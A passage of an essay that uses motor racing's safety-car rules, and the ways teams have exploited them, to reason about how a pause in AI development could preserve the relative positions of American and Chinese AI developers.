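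Once a queue has formed behind a safety car, a driver who makes a pit stop can lose very little time, because the queue is slow enough to catch. But the driver loses a place to every car that was close behind and did not stop. If the leader's rivals all stop too, the leader may lose nothing by stopping.

### Order and gaps

A safety car keeps the cars in order but closes most of the gaps between them, while a virtual safety car is meant to preserve both the order and the gaps.

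Bunching the cars behind a safety car gives marshals longer periods without traffic than a virtual safety car does. Suppose 22 cars are circulating at 36 metres per second on a 5-kilometre track. If they are spread out evenly, one passes the wreck about every 6 seconds. If they queue behind a safety car with gaps of 55 metres, the queue is about 1.3 kilometres long, and marshals get around 100 seconds without traffic on every lap. The virtual safety car preserves the leader's advantage but gives marshals less uninterrupted time to work, which may explain why Formula One keeps both procedures.

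Suspending a race also closes the gaps. The cars line up in the pit lane in the order they held when officials could last establish everyone's position. While they wait, teams may repair genuine accident damage and change tyres, so no one loses time by fitting new ones.

### Endurance racing and closed pits

Endurance racing's equivalent of a virtual safety car is the full-course yellow. Under the FIA (2025) rules for the 2026 WEC season, all cars slow to 80 km/h in single file and keep their distance from the cars in front and behind. The FIA intends it for jobs that take no longer than one lap at that speed, which would be about ten minutes on the 13.6-kilometre lap at Le Mans. FIA WEC promises a countdown of at least 20 seconds, with 5 seconds' tolerance at the end, so that all the cars can brake together. A safety car comes with no countdown, according to FIA WEC's *Briefing Notes* for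 a later 2026 race.

The pit entry closes as soon as officials announce a full-course yellow. A car in trouble may still come in for an emergency stop, in which the team can add 8 seconds' worth of fuel and fix damaged tyres or dangerous bodywork. The car must stop again once the pits reopen. A car that needs more work must lose at least one lap. A car that breaks these rules gets a stop-and-go penalty and must stand still in the pits for three minutes.

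Closing the pit entry under a full-course yellow stops teams from gaining an advantage by pitting while their rivals are slowed. The pit lane at Le Mans is 532 metres long, and a car takes 32 seconds to drive through it at the 60 km/h limit. A rival on the track covers about the same distance in 10 seconds at 200 km/h, but needs 24 seconds at 80 km/h under a full-course yellow. Driving through the pit lane would therefore put a car 22 seconds behind during normal racing, but only 8 seconds behind under a full-course yellow if the entry were open. The closure can be hard on a team that was about to refuel, which is probably why the emergency stop exists.

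A uniform speed limit also preserves gaps in metres rather than in seconds. Two cars 1,200 metres apart on a fast stretch, where they average 60 metres per second, are 20 seconds apart. If the race restarts while they are on a twisting stretch where they average 40 metres per second, the same 1,200 metres becomes a 30-second gap. Formula One's separate minimum time for each sector should reduce this distortion if the minimum is longer where cars are normally slower.

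Organisers can also slow cars on only part of the track. The Dutch National Racing Team developed an early version, called Code 60, in the late 2000s and tried it at the Zandvoort circuit. It slowed cars to a set speed near an accident, without bunching the field, and let them race everywhere else. Le Mans now has nine such slow zones, each with an 80 km/h limit and a ban on overtaking. Marshals show a "NEXT SLOW" board at the post before the zone, and a display in the car repeats the warning.

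A slow zone delays every car by the same amount of time, as long as it stays in force until they have all gone through. If officials lift it before the chaser has gone through, the leader loses part of its lead. For example, if the leader enters an 80 km/h zone 20 seconds before the chaser, it will be 444 metres ahead while both are in the zone. If the zone ends just as the leader reaches the far side, the chaser can cover those 444 metres at 200 km/h, and the lead shrinks to 8 seconds.

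The Le Mans circuit is so long that the race uses three safety cars at once. Under the 24 Hours of Le Mans' supplementary regulations (2026), the cars form a queue behind each safety car, and the three queues merge into one when the track is clear. Cars ahead of their own category's leader in the queue then drive round to the back, which is called the "pass-around". Officials skip both the merge and the pass-around in the last 60 minutes of the race. A driver separated from a rival by a safety car in that hour therefore restarts in a different queue, with little time left to make up the distance.

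### Two crashes that took the decision away from drivers

Until 2003, NASCAR drivers could keep racing to the start/finish line after a caution began. A lapped car that passed the leader before the line regained its lap, so the drivers furthest behind were among those with the most to gain from ignoring a wreck. A "gentlemen's agreement" among the drivers governed how hard they raced, according to Autosport's *NASCAR scraps yellow flag rule*.

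That April, NASCAR's president, Mike Helton, said there were no plans to change this. Jayski (2003) records that his reasons were partly technical, because NASCAR could not yet establish every car's exact position when a caution began. In September, Dale Jarrett crashed at New Hampshire and sat in his wrecked car on the racing line while others drove past at full speed. AP's *Body gets tough, changes flag rule* reports that within days NASCAR banned overtaking from the moment officials display the caution, starting with that weekend's race at Dover. It seems more likely that the crash made NASCAR willing to accept an imperfect measurement than that the technology had improved in five months.

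Officials need to measure the order accurately. When Formula One first used a safety car, in Canada in 1973, its driver pulled in front of the wrong competitor, and officials needed hours to work out who had won. NASCAR now uses video replay and sensors in the track, called scoring loops. It divides its races into stages and awards points at the end of the early ones. Since August 2026, if a caution begins within the last 10 laps of the first or second stage, the stage ends early, and NASCAR uses the loops and replay to determine the top 10 from their positions when the caution began (NASCAR, 2026).

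NASCAR's field is "frozen" only briefly, though. The cars queue behind a pace car (the American term for a safety car), and once the pits open, the leaders usually stop together and can gain or lose places. Drivers who are a lap down can get it back in two ways. The free pass, which replaced the chance to race back to the line, gives a lap to the highest-placed lapped car at each caution. The wave-around lets lapped cars that are ahead of the leaders in the queue, because they stayed out while the leaders pitted, gain a lap by driving round to the back of the field. The cars then restart two abreast, with second place beside the leader.

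Formula One changed its caution rules after Jules Bianchi's crash at the Japanese Grand Prix in October 2014. Adrian Sutil had gone off the wet track, and marshals were waving double yellow flags while a recovery vehicle removed his car. Bianchi lost control at the same place, hit the vehicle, and died of his injuries the following July. An FIA panel found that he had not slowed enough to avoid losing control. But the flags did not indicate how much to slow, and any driver who slowed more than the others lost time to them. In 2015 the FIA introduced the virtual safety car, which set one minimum time for all drivers instead of leaving each to judge how much to slow.

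In both series, drivers already had a duty to be careful and faced physical danger, but not all of them slowed down enough, because each decided alone how much time to give up. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the previous section's account of why competitors refuse to slow down alone.

The designs compare as follows, using the 20-second lead from the example:

| Procedure | Order of the cars | What is left of the lead | Pit stops |
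|---|---|---|---|
| Formula One virtual safety car | Kept | 20 seconds | Tyre changes only |
| Formula One safety car | Kept, but lapped cars may regain a lap | About 1 second | Tyre changes only |
| WEC full-course yellow | Kept | 20 seconds if the track is equally fast throughout | Emergencies, or with the loss of a lap |
| Le Mans slow zone | Kept within the zone | 20 seconds if both cars drive the whole zone while it is in force | Open |
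| NASCAR caution | Frozen at first, then changed by pit stops, free passes and wave-arounds | Almost nothing | Open once the field has lined up |

### Why drivers accept the rules

Any explanation of why drivers comply with caution rules is partly inference, because rulebooks list duties and penalties but not what drivers think of them. One likely reason is that teams agree to the rules before the season, when nobody knows who will be leading at the next caution. A driver who loses a 20-second lead to a safety car in one race may gain from one in another, which makes bad luck easier to bear. This depends on there being many races, because the leader of a one-off contest has no later race in which to recover the loss.

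The rules also apply to everyone at once. The race director does not decide how much each driver should slow down, and cannot exempt a favourite from the minimum times. This makes it harder to accuse officials of choosing the winner, although the rules can still affect drivers unequally, as in the pit-stop example.

Drivers can trust that their rivals have slowed down, because officials check every car in every sector. Ordinary yellow flags at Le Mans have no set speed to check, and it is up to drivers to show that they respected the flag.

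Stewards, rather than the race director, impose penalties, and they do so quickly. For speeding under a virtual safety car, Formula One's stewards can add 5 or 10 seconds to a driver's time, or order the driver to go through the pit lane or stop there. In the example above, a driver who stayed at full speed for 10 seconds would gain 240 metres, worth 4 seconds at racing speed, so even the mildest penalty would outweigh the gain. Teams have still found ways to benefit from caution periods, often without speeding.

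Rules that leave more to judgement cause more trouble. NASCAR drivers must maintain a "reasonable speed" during a caution to keep their place. Sportskeeda's *Kyle Busch and Bubba Wallace incidents force NASCAR into clarifying track positioning* describes two decisions that were hard to reconcile. In one race, officials let three drivers directly involved in a crash reclaim their positions, which dropped Bubba Wallace to ninth. In another, at Nashville, Kyle Busch hit the wall while avoiding a crash and the rest of the field passed him, but officials still let him restart fourth.

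Competitors and spectators also lose patience with cautions that go on too long. Crandall (2026) reported in *NASCAR to implement new stage break procedure this weekend* that NASCAR introduced its new stage rule in response to criticism of lengthy caution periods, most recently at Indianapolis. Officials can end a stage early to avoid following one caution with a short run of racing and then another caution for the stage break.

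## How have caution periods been exploited, and what does that record show?

Teams have faked hazards to bring out a safety car and found legal ways to gain while their rivals are driving slowly. Officials have also decided races by how they used their discretion.

### Causing a caution

At the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix, Renault had one of its drivers crash so that the other could win. Formula One cars still refuelled during races then, and when the safety car came out, the rules closed the pit lane until all the cars had lined up. This gave a large advantage to a driver who had refuelled just before, because the queue brought that driver up behind the leaders, who then lost places when they stopped for fuel.

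Fernando Alonso qualified 15th and started with enough fuel for only 14 or 15 laps. *Full detailed WMSC 'Singapore-gate' verdict* (World Motor Sport Council, 2009) describes what happened next. Renault called Alonso in on lap 12, and he rejoined last. On lap 14 his teammate, Nelson Piquet Jr, crashed at Turn 17. Piquet said that Pat Symonds, the team's engineering director, had picked the place on a map because cranes could not reach it quickly. When the track was clear, most of the field went in to refuel, and Alonso rose to fifth and went on to win. The drivers still ahead of him at that point either had a long stop to come or faced penalties for using the pits during the safety car period.

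Other people in the sport were suspicious immediately, and Piquet's father told an FIA official privately that the crash might have been deliberate. The FIA decided it did not have enough evidence to investigate. Piquet Jr was still under contract to Renault, and the FIA understood that he would not make a statement. He made one in July 2009, in return for immunity, after Renault had sacked him. Data from his car showed that he had kept the throttle fully open while his wheels were spinning, when a driver would normally lift off. The stewards found this suggestive but not conclusive on its own. Symonds declined to answer questions about the plan. A Renault employee known as Witness X, who had objected to it beforehand, later confirmed that Symonds had discussed it with the team principal, Flavio Briatore. Renault had an internal whistleblowing policy, but reports would have gone to the people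 who had planned the crash.

The council disqualified Renault but suspended the penalty until the end of 2011, to apply only if the team committed a comparable offence. It banned Briatore from FIA events indefinitely and Symonds for five years. It found no evidence that Alonso knew of the plan, and he kept the win. A French court overturned both bans in January 2010.

Officials had dealt with a simpler case very differently two years earlier. At the end of qualifying in Monaco in 2006, Michael Schumacher held the fastest time when he overshot a corner and brought out yellow flags, which stopped his rivals from beating his time. According to GPFans' *F1 stars urge FIA to implement infamous SCHUMACHER RULE in Monaco*, the stewards judged that he had done it on purpose and sent him to the back of the grid, which took away his entire gain before the race began.

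The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on whether a cheat who is caught keeps the gain. Let G be the value of the gain, d the probability that officials prove the offence, and P the penalty. If the cheat keeps the gain when caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever G > dP. If officials take the gain away, it is worthwhile only when (1 − d)G > dP. Suppose the gain is worth 10 units and officials prove a quarter of offences. The penalty then has to exceed 40 units to deter a team that would keep the gain, but only 30 if the team would lose it. Both penalties are several times the gain because most offences in this example go unpunished.

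Felipe Massa, the driver who lost most at Singapore, is still in court. He was leading for Ferrari before the crash, but had a botched pit stop during the safety car period, finished 13th, and went on to lose the championship to Lewis Hamilton by one point. In 2023 a German journalist published an interview with Bernie Ecclestone, who ran Formula One's business side in 2008. Ecclestone reportedly said that he and Max Mosley, then the FIA's president, learned soon after the race that the crash was deliberate, and agreed to keep quiet to protect the sport from scandal. Ecclestone does not recall the interview and disputes its accuracy. If the account is right, the people best placed to order an investigation had a strong reason not to. Mosley also signed the 2009 verdict, which attributes the delay to a lack of evidence.

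Massa sued Ecclestone, the FIA and Formula One Management in 2024 for about £64 million. The High Court's *Felipe Massa v Formula One Management Limited* (2025) summarises a ruling that the FIA arguably had a duty to investigate, but owed it to its members, not to Massa personally. The judge refused to declare that Massa would have been champion, saying that a court could not be asked to rewrite the result. In March 2026, when only a claim of conspiracy was left, the judge ordered the defendants to pay Massa £250,000 in legal costs, according to Speedcafe (2026). The UK Supreme Court's *Massa and others (Respondents) v Ecclestone (Appellant)* (2026) lists a hearing for 2 and 3 February 2027 on whether that claim has a basis in law. If the defendants win, the case ends without a trial (Nichol, 2026, *Date set for appeal in £64 million Felipe Massa court case*). Even if Massa eventually wins,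 he can only receive money, more than 18 years after the race.

In NASCAR, the best-known case came at Richmond in September 2013, in the last race before the Chase, a playoff for the season's leading drivers. Ryan Newman was leading with seven laps left when Clint Bowyer of Michael Waltrip Racing spun and brought out a caution. That cost Newman what looked like a certain victory, according to Fox Sports' *NASCAR hits MWR with heavy penalty* (2013). The team's general manager, Ty Norris, then ordered Bowyer's teammate Brian Vickers into the pits. Martin Truex Jr., the team's third driver, won the last spot in the Chase on a tiebreaker with Newman.

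NASCAR acted within two days. It took 50 points from each of the three drivers, fined the team $300,000 and suspended Norris indefinitely, according to NASCAR's *Point reductions and $300,000 fine are handed out* (2013). It applied the deductions before setting the Chase field, so Truex dropped out and Newman took his place. This repaired most of the damage, though Newman did not get the race win back. Bowyer, whose spin caused the caution, lost very little. He had already qualified, and the deduction did not affect his position in the Chase, according to CBS News' *Newman Replaces Truex In Chase As NASCAR Hands Out Penalties*.

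In its announcement, NASCAR said the team had tried to manipulate the outcome, but made no finding about whether Bowyer spun on purpose. Fox News connected Norris' suspension to his radio instructions to Vickers about the pit stop. The team denied having a complex plan. A spin is easy to explain as a mistake, so officials may find it easier to punish what a team does after a false caution than the act that caused it. After the penalties, NASCAR required drivers to race at full effort for the best finish they can get, but this has not ended manipulation. In 2024, NASCAR punished three more teams over a playoff race at Martinsville.

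### Gaining within a caution

The pit-lane closure that Renault exploited was itself meant to prevent an abuse. Before 2007, a driver who needed fuel could gain by racing back to the pits as soon as the safety car came out, sometimes through the scene of the accident, and closing the pits removed that incentive.

But a driver about to run out of fuel could not wait. Sky Sports reports that Rubens Barrichello, Nick Heidfeld and Robert Kubica all entered the closed pits in 2008 and accepted a 10-second stop-and-go penalty rather than run dry. Pitpass' *FIA scraps pit lane rule* (2009) adds Heikki Kovalainen, who dropped to the back of the field in Australia, and Nico Rosberg, who was second in Singapore when he had to stop. The rule applied to everyone, but it hurt whoever happened to be low on fuel. RaceFans suggests that Alonso might have won the 2007 title if he had not lost points this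 way at Montreal that year.

The closure also created a new danger. Most of the field had to wait and then made their pit stops at the same moment, which RaceFans (2009) blames for potentially dangerous incidents at Montreal and Singapore. The FIA dropped the rule in January 2009, six months before Piquet confessed, so the change was not a response to Renault's cheating. Charlie Whiting, the race director, called the rule "a bad one" in Autosport's *FIA confirms new safety car rules* (2009).

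The replacement rule dealt with the speeding by setting a minimum time for the drive back to the pits. When the safety car came out, software in each car calculated this time from the car's position and showed it on the dashboard. The pits could stay open because no driver could gain by rushing to them. Teams and drivers had worked on the idea during 2008, and the FIA tested the software at several races before adopting the rule.

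Even this needed fixing. In 2010 the FIA also began limiting drivers to a set speed while they caught up with the safety car queue, so that nobody could gain by rushing to join it. A year later it extended the limit from one lap to two to give the field more time to form up (Motorsport Week, *Minor changes to safety car and pit rules*, 2011).

A competitor can also gain a lot without breaking any rule. At the 2018 Australian Grand Prix, Sebastian Vettel of Ferrari led Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes by about 12 seconds, but Hamilton had already changed tyres and Vettel still had to. Drivers normally lost about 23 seconds by stopping there, so Vettel should have come out more than 10 seconds behind. Then a Haas car broke down, and officials called a virtual safety car. Sky Sports' *Australian GP* (2018) notes that this slowed cars on the track but put no extra limit on speed in the pit lane. Vettel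 stopped while Hamilton was driving slowly, came out just ahead, and won.

The arithmetic from the previous section fits this well. If a car would take 5 seconds to drive past the pits at racing speed, a stop that costs 23 seconds means 28 seconds between pit entry and exit. With rivals at 60% of racing speed, the cost falls to 0.6 × 28 − 5, or 11.8 seconds, which is almost exactly Vettel's lead. (The 5 seconds and the 60% are assumptions.)

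Mercedes had used software beforehand to calculate how close Hamilton had to stay to Vettel to be safe if a virtual safety car came out. The result was about 15 seconds, but the correct number was slightly under 13, the team's Andrew Shovlin told RaceFans (2018). Hamilton could have driven faster, but the team thought he was safe and had him saving fuel and tyres. (Sky's 12-second gap would be just inside the corrected limit, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Nobody had done anything wrong, so there was no penalty. The 2026 rules still allow tyre changes under a virtual safety car, so a driver can still gain in the same way.

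The outcome in Melbourne was mostly luck, but both teams had prepared for a caution before one occurred. Ferrari left Vettel out on old tyres and was ready to take advantage of one. Mercedes drove part of the race to a target that mattered only if officials slowed the field. Well-funded competitors plan around a caution rule as soon as it exists, even when no caution is in effect.

Drivers also gained a little time by exploiting how the virtual safety car measures speed. After the Spanish Grand Prix in May 2018, Vettel said everybody was taking odd lines around the track to beat the system. Motorsport Week's *Charlie Whiting dismisses Sebastian Vettel’s VSC manipulation claims* (2018) reports that Whiting at first dismissed this. By the Canadian race in June, he had changed his mind. The software checked each car every 50 metres, using its distance from the timing line, so a driver who took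 a shorter path could get slightly further round the track in the permitted time. Whiting put the gain at up to about 150 milliseconds a lap, or roughly 9 metres at racing speed, and said this was "worth having" in Formula One. *FIA backs Vettel's claim that drivers can gain under VSC* reports that he promised a fix.

This is the most instructive of the small cases because the FIA wrote the software, had every car's data, and still learned about the flaw from Vettel, a competitor who was using it. He had little to lose by speaking up, because his rivals were using it too, so it gave him no advantage over them.

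Some complaints are much weaker, since a driver who loses a place at a restart has reason to suspect a trick. At Suzuka, Romain Grosjean said that Sergio Pérez had "cheated" when Pérez closed a 2.4-second gap and passed him after a virtual safety car. But according to RaceFans, Pérez was on soft tyres that warmed up faster than Grosjean's mediums, which could explain much of his gain.

Improving safety can also make a caution affect drivers less equally. The FIA later added a separate speed limit for stretches of track under double yellow flags. When a driver enters one of these stretches under a virtual safety car, the target time resets and the stricter limit applies. RaceFans notes that some drivers may now gain or lose more time than before. The change works against the virtual safety car's aim of keeping the gaps between cars constant, though the safety benefit may well be worth it.

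New loopholes keep appearing in the rules. In a wet race that began behind the safety car, a driver starting from the pit lane could wait for the track to dry and then join on intermediate tyres, while everyone already on the track had to use full wet tyres and stop to change them. Autosport reported that the FIA planned to close this loophole by making pit-lane starters complete all the formation laps.

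### Officials' discretion

The most disputed caution in Formula One decided the 2021 championship. Lewis Hamilton was leading the final race, at Abu Dhabi, with Max Verstappen second, when Nicholas Latifi crashed on lap 53 of 58 and the safety car came out. Verstappen stopped for new soft tyres, and Hamilton stayed out on old hard ones. The safety car erased Hamilton's lead, but five cars he had lapped were between him and Verstappen in the queue.

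Under Article 48.12 of the regulations, once officials announced that lapped cars could overtake, "any cars that have been lapped by the leader" were "required to pass the cars on the lead lap and the safety car". Once the last lapped car had passed the leader, the safety car was to return to the pits "at the end of the following lap". Autosport's *Full FIA stewards’ verdict on Mercedes protest over Abu Dhabi GP* reproduces the main passages.

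The race director, Michael Masi, first announced on lap 56 that lapped cars would not overtake. Christian Horner, the principal of Verstappen's team, Red Bull, asked him by radio why the lapped cars were not being moved out of the way and told him, "You only need one racing lap." On lap 57, Masi ordered the five cars between Hamilton and Verstappen to pass, left the other three lapped cars where they were, and announced that the safety car would come in at the end of that lap. Verstappen overtook Hamilton on the last lap and became champion.

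Either of the simpler options would have been better for Hamilton. If all eight lapped cars had passed and the safety car had stayed out for the following lap, the race would have finished behind it. If none had passed, Verstappen would have had one lap to pass five cars and then Hamilton. Only Masi's combination gave Verstappen a clear run with a lap to go.

Mercedes protested. Red Bull replied that "any" does not mean "all", and that Article 15.3 gave the race director overriding authority over the safety car. The stewards accepted that Article 48.12 might not have been applied fully, but held that Article 48.13 took precedence because it required the safety car to come in once officials had displayed the message that it would. This result is strange because Masi had displayed the message himself, so by the same reasoning a race director could avoid the rule about when to restart by announcing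 a restart. The stewards also refused to take the result from the end of lap 57, because that would have shortened the race retroactively. Mercedes gave notice of an appeal and then dropped it.

The FIA's review, published in Autosport's *The FIA report on the 2021 F1 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix* (2022), found that Masi had acted in good faith and attributed the partial unlapping to human error. It found that he had too many jobs, and that both teams' radio messages had distracted and might have influenced him. It also noted that the teams had said in earlier meetings that they wanted races to finish at racing speed where that was safe. They had agreed on this aim but had not settled what should happen if the procedure left too few laps to achieve it.

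The FIA changed "any" to "all" in the rule on lapped cars passing the safety car. The rule now specifies which cars must pass, but the race director still decides whether to let lapped cars through at all. The FIA also introduced software to list the lapped cars, which officials had previously identified by hand. It replaced Masi with two race directors who took turns, planned a remote control room to support them, and recommended ending direct radio lobbying by team principals. One early test went well. Officials could not restart the 2022 Italian Grand Prix in time, so it finished behind the safety car, to the crowd's annoyance.

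NASCAR officials have faced the opposite suspicion, that they call unnecessary cautions. Debris can be a real hazard, but a caution for debris also bunches up the field and makes the finish more exciting. Tony Stewart, then a two-time champion, complained in 2007 that NASCAR was using debris cautions to manage its races, and compared the sport to professional wrestling. NASCAR sells tickets and television rights, so it has a financial interest in close finishes even though it does not mind who wins.

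Outsiders cannot tell from a late debris caution alone why officials called it. Researchers could test whether officials call more of them when the leader is far ahead, after controlling for the track, the number of cars running and the laps left. Even a strong pattern would not prove that any particular caution was false. Publishing a picture of the debris every time would help more, because competitors could check the hazard themselves.

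### How much carries over to AI

This record is evidence of how skilled competitors treat a known rule when a lot depends on it, but it is poor evidence of how often they cheat. The public learned about Singapore because Renault sacked a driver who knew about it, and the evidence at Richmond included a conversation on the team's radio. A team with no disgruntled driver or incriminating radio traffic might never have appeared in the record. For the same reason, a lack of known cases after a rule change does not show that the change worked.

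The Formula One record also has no control group, and officials often changed several things within a few years. For example, the FIA reopened the pits in 2009 and banned refuelling from 2010. Either change would have weakened Renault's plan, so it is hard to know how much the 2009 penalties helped deter another team.

AI development also differs from racing in ways that mostly make a pause harder to police. Racing teams choose to enter a championship and accept its governing body's rules. Even so, Briatore refused to attend the council's hearing, arguing that he held no FIA licence and did not have to answer to it. AI companies in different countries have no common governing body that could exclude them. Race officials can measure every car's position continuously, while much of an AI developer's progress happens inside its own buildings and cannot be expressed as a single number.

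At Abu Dhabi, both teams knew there were five laps left and could work out what one lap of racing was worth. By contrast, nobody knows where the finish of the AI race is, or whether there is one. This uncertainty might make a pause harder to exploit precisely, since a developer cannot tell exactly what three extra months would gain it. But it also makes a developer's losses harder to calculate and compensate.

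We can therefore learn more about AI from racing's failures than from its successes. Drivers slow down under a virtual safety car, but officials can check them in every sector, so their compliance is weak evidence that AI companies would slow down too. Renault faked a hazard in front of television cameras while the FIA was receiving data from the car, so a similar fraud is at least as plausible in a less visible industry. One weakness in this argument is that racing teams get far more practice at exploiting cautions. They face them throughout a season and employ specialists to save fractions of a second, whereas an AI company might face one pause in a decade and have no routine for exploiting it. A company could also be much more worried than a racing team about public anger or the hazard itself.

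Some lessons hold as long as competitors respond to incentives. If a competitor would gain from a pause and can cause the event that triggers it, the rules should not rely on that competitor's honesty. A rule identical for everyone can still do the most harm to whoever is at an awkward stage when it takes effect, as it did to the drivers who were low on fuel. An official with discretion will come under pressure at the worst moment, so the rules should set out in advance the order of steps for a restart and what happens if time runs out. Outside data was suggestive but not decisive at Singapore, so investigators need people inside the company to be able to report to someone other than their own managers.

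Motorsport's practice of repeatedly repairing its rules is harder to copy. Formula One closed the pits in 2007, reopened them in 2009, adjusted the speed limit in 2011, introduced the virtual safety car in 2015, and was still finding flaws in it in 2018. Each repair followed races in which someone had lost out, and the new version could always be tried in another race. If an AI pause happens only once, its designers will have to find the loopholes in rehearsals, preferably by paying people from the companies to look for them.

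## Which relative position could an AI pause preserve?

Motor racing's caution rules preserve the order of the cars, and some also preserve the gaps between them. AI developers' relative positions also depend on computing power, money and staff, and a pause that holds one of these steady can shift another. Drafters of a pause would have to choose which measure to protect and what to offer competitors whose position worsens on the others.

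### Measures of position

Rank is the simplest measure, but it depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, revised its main index in late October 2026, adding harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model, ranked fourth in the world on the old version and 12th on the new one. Newer American models may also have pushed it down. But models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled nearly all of the top ten places, so Kimi's maker, Moonshot, could still have been close to fourth among companies.

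A lead in months is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score, so analysts have to choose what to compare. Suppose a follower scores 47 in September, and the leader released a model scoring 45 in January and another scoring 50 in May. The follower is eight months behind if analysts use the January model and four if they use the May model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's scores and measure the distance between the curves.

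Benchmark scores measure the gap in capability, but they are a poor guide to how many copies of a model its owner can run. That number depends on compute, and the US lead over China is much larger in compute than in model quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute capacity, including that of other countries, at 77% and China's at 12%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about nine to one and describes it as a lead of several years.

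American companies also have far more money. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. According to the think tank Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

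Access to talent is harder to score. *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang, argues that higher pay and better access to compute still draw Chinese researchers to American labs. But the Stanford index found that AI talent migration to the United States had fallen by 89%. Both could be true, since a country can remain the most attractive destination while fewer people move there.

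A country's position also differs from that of its companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer overtook another during a pause, China's position would stay the same, but the overtaken company would have a serious complaint.

### How far ahead is the United States?

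Most recent estimates put the American lead at between four and nine months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, estimates four to eight months, and Wang estimates six to nine. The research group Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

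The gap looks much smaller or larger on other measures. Stanford's index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, however, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which was 28% lower than the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) Signatories to a treaty promising to "preserve the gap" would need to agree on how to measure it.

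They would also have to agree on whether the gap is growing. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported a widening gap and judged DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. Stanford's figures show the gap narrowing from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. In September, the China scholar Samm Sacks called it "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

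A freeze helps the follower if the leader is pulling away, and helps the leader if the follower is catching up. An American negotiator should therefore be wary of a freeze if they believe CAISI that the US lead is growing, and keen on one if they believe Stanford that it is shrinking.

### A leader six months ahead

Suppose a leader has 24 points of capability, a follower has 18, and each gains one point a month. The leader is six points, or six months, ahead. A regulator could slow them down in three ways.

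An equal calendar halt stops both competitors' AI development for the same length of time. An equal percentage cut reduces each competitor's research compute by the same share. A common capability ceiling forbids anyone from going above a fixed level but lets those below it continue.

The effect of a compute cut depends on how research speed responds to compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed follows the square root of compute, halving research compute reduces speed to about 71%. After six months, the two developers would stand as follows:

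| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Equal calendar halt | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Research compute halved for both | 28.2 | 22.2 | 6 |
| Ceiling at 24 points | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Ceiling at 27 points | 27 | 24 | 3 |

The halt preserves the gap by either measure. The compute cut keeps it at six points, but the follower needs 8.5 months to cover them, so the leader's advantage lasts longer while the cut is in force. Under the ceiling, the follower narrows the gap for as long as the leader has to wait. A ceiling is attractive for safety because it stops the most dangerous model without restricting weaker ones, but a leader that agrees to it gives up its lead in capability.

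These results change if the two developers were moving at different speeds beforehand. If the leader had been improving by 1.5 points a month, six more months of racing would have widened the gap to nine points. A halt keeps the gap at six points, three fewer than under racing, while the compute cut lets it grow to 8.1. A leader that is pulling away would therefore prefer the cut, and its rival would prefer the halt.

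Under other models of research, the cut sets developers back by less equal amounts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task an AI can complete. If this model is right, halving every developer's compute once would eventually set each one back by the time its compute takes to double. A leader whose compute doubles every six months would lose six months, and a follower whose compute doubles every year would lose a year. The model relies on the disputed assumption that software improvements alone cannot produce runaway progress.

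An equal cut also differs from an equal cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that each company uses to make its AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work, so the cap would force it to cut that work by 77%. A rival using 30% would have to cut by only half.

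None of the three rules preserves revenue. If companies can keep serving customers while research stops, the company with the most customers earns the most during the pause and can buy the most chips for the restart. One option in the AI Futures Project's plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. An established company could presumably fill that quota more easily than a new one, which might have to leave chips idle.

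### When the follower copies the leader

The example assumes that the follower makes all of its own progress, but real followers learn a lot from the leader. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. A follower can also steal the leader's algorithms or its model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

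tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The derived part includes distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. They argue that today's gap matters less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, and that depends on how large each part is.

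The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, although it is only 4–8 months behind. If the lead is six months, this implies that Chinese developers would advance at half their usual speed on average, because they would soon have little left to copy. The figure is a third for a four-month lead and two thirds for an eight-month lead. The estimate is uncertain, but it seems right that a leader stopping alone loses ground more slowly than its lead in months suggests.

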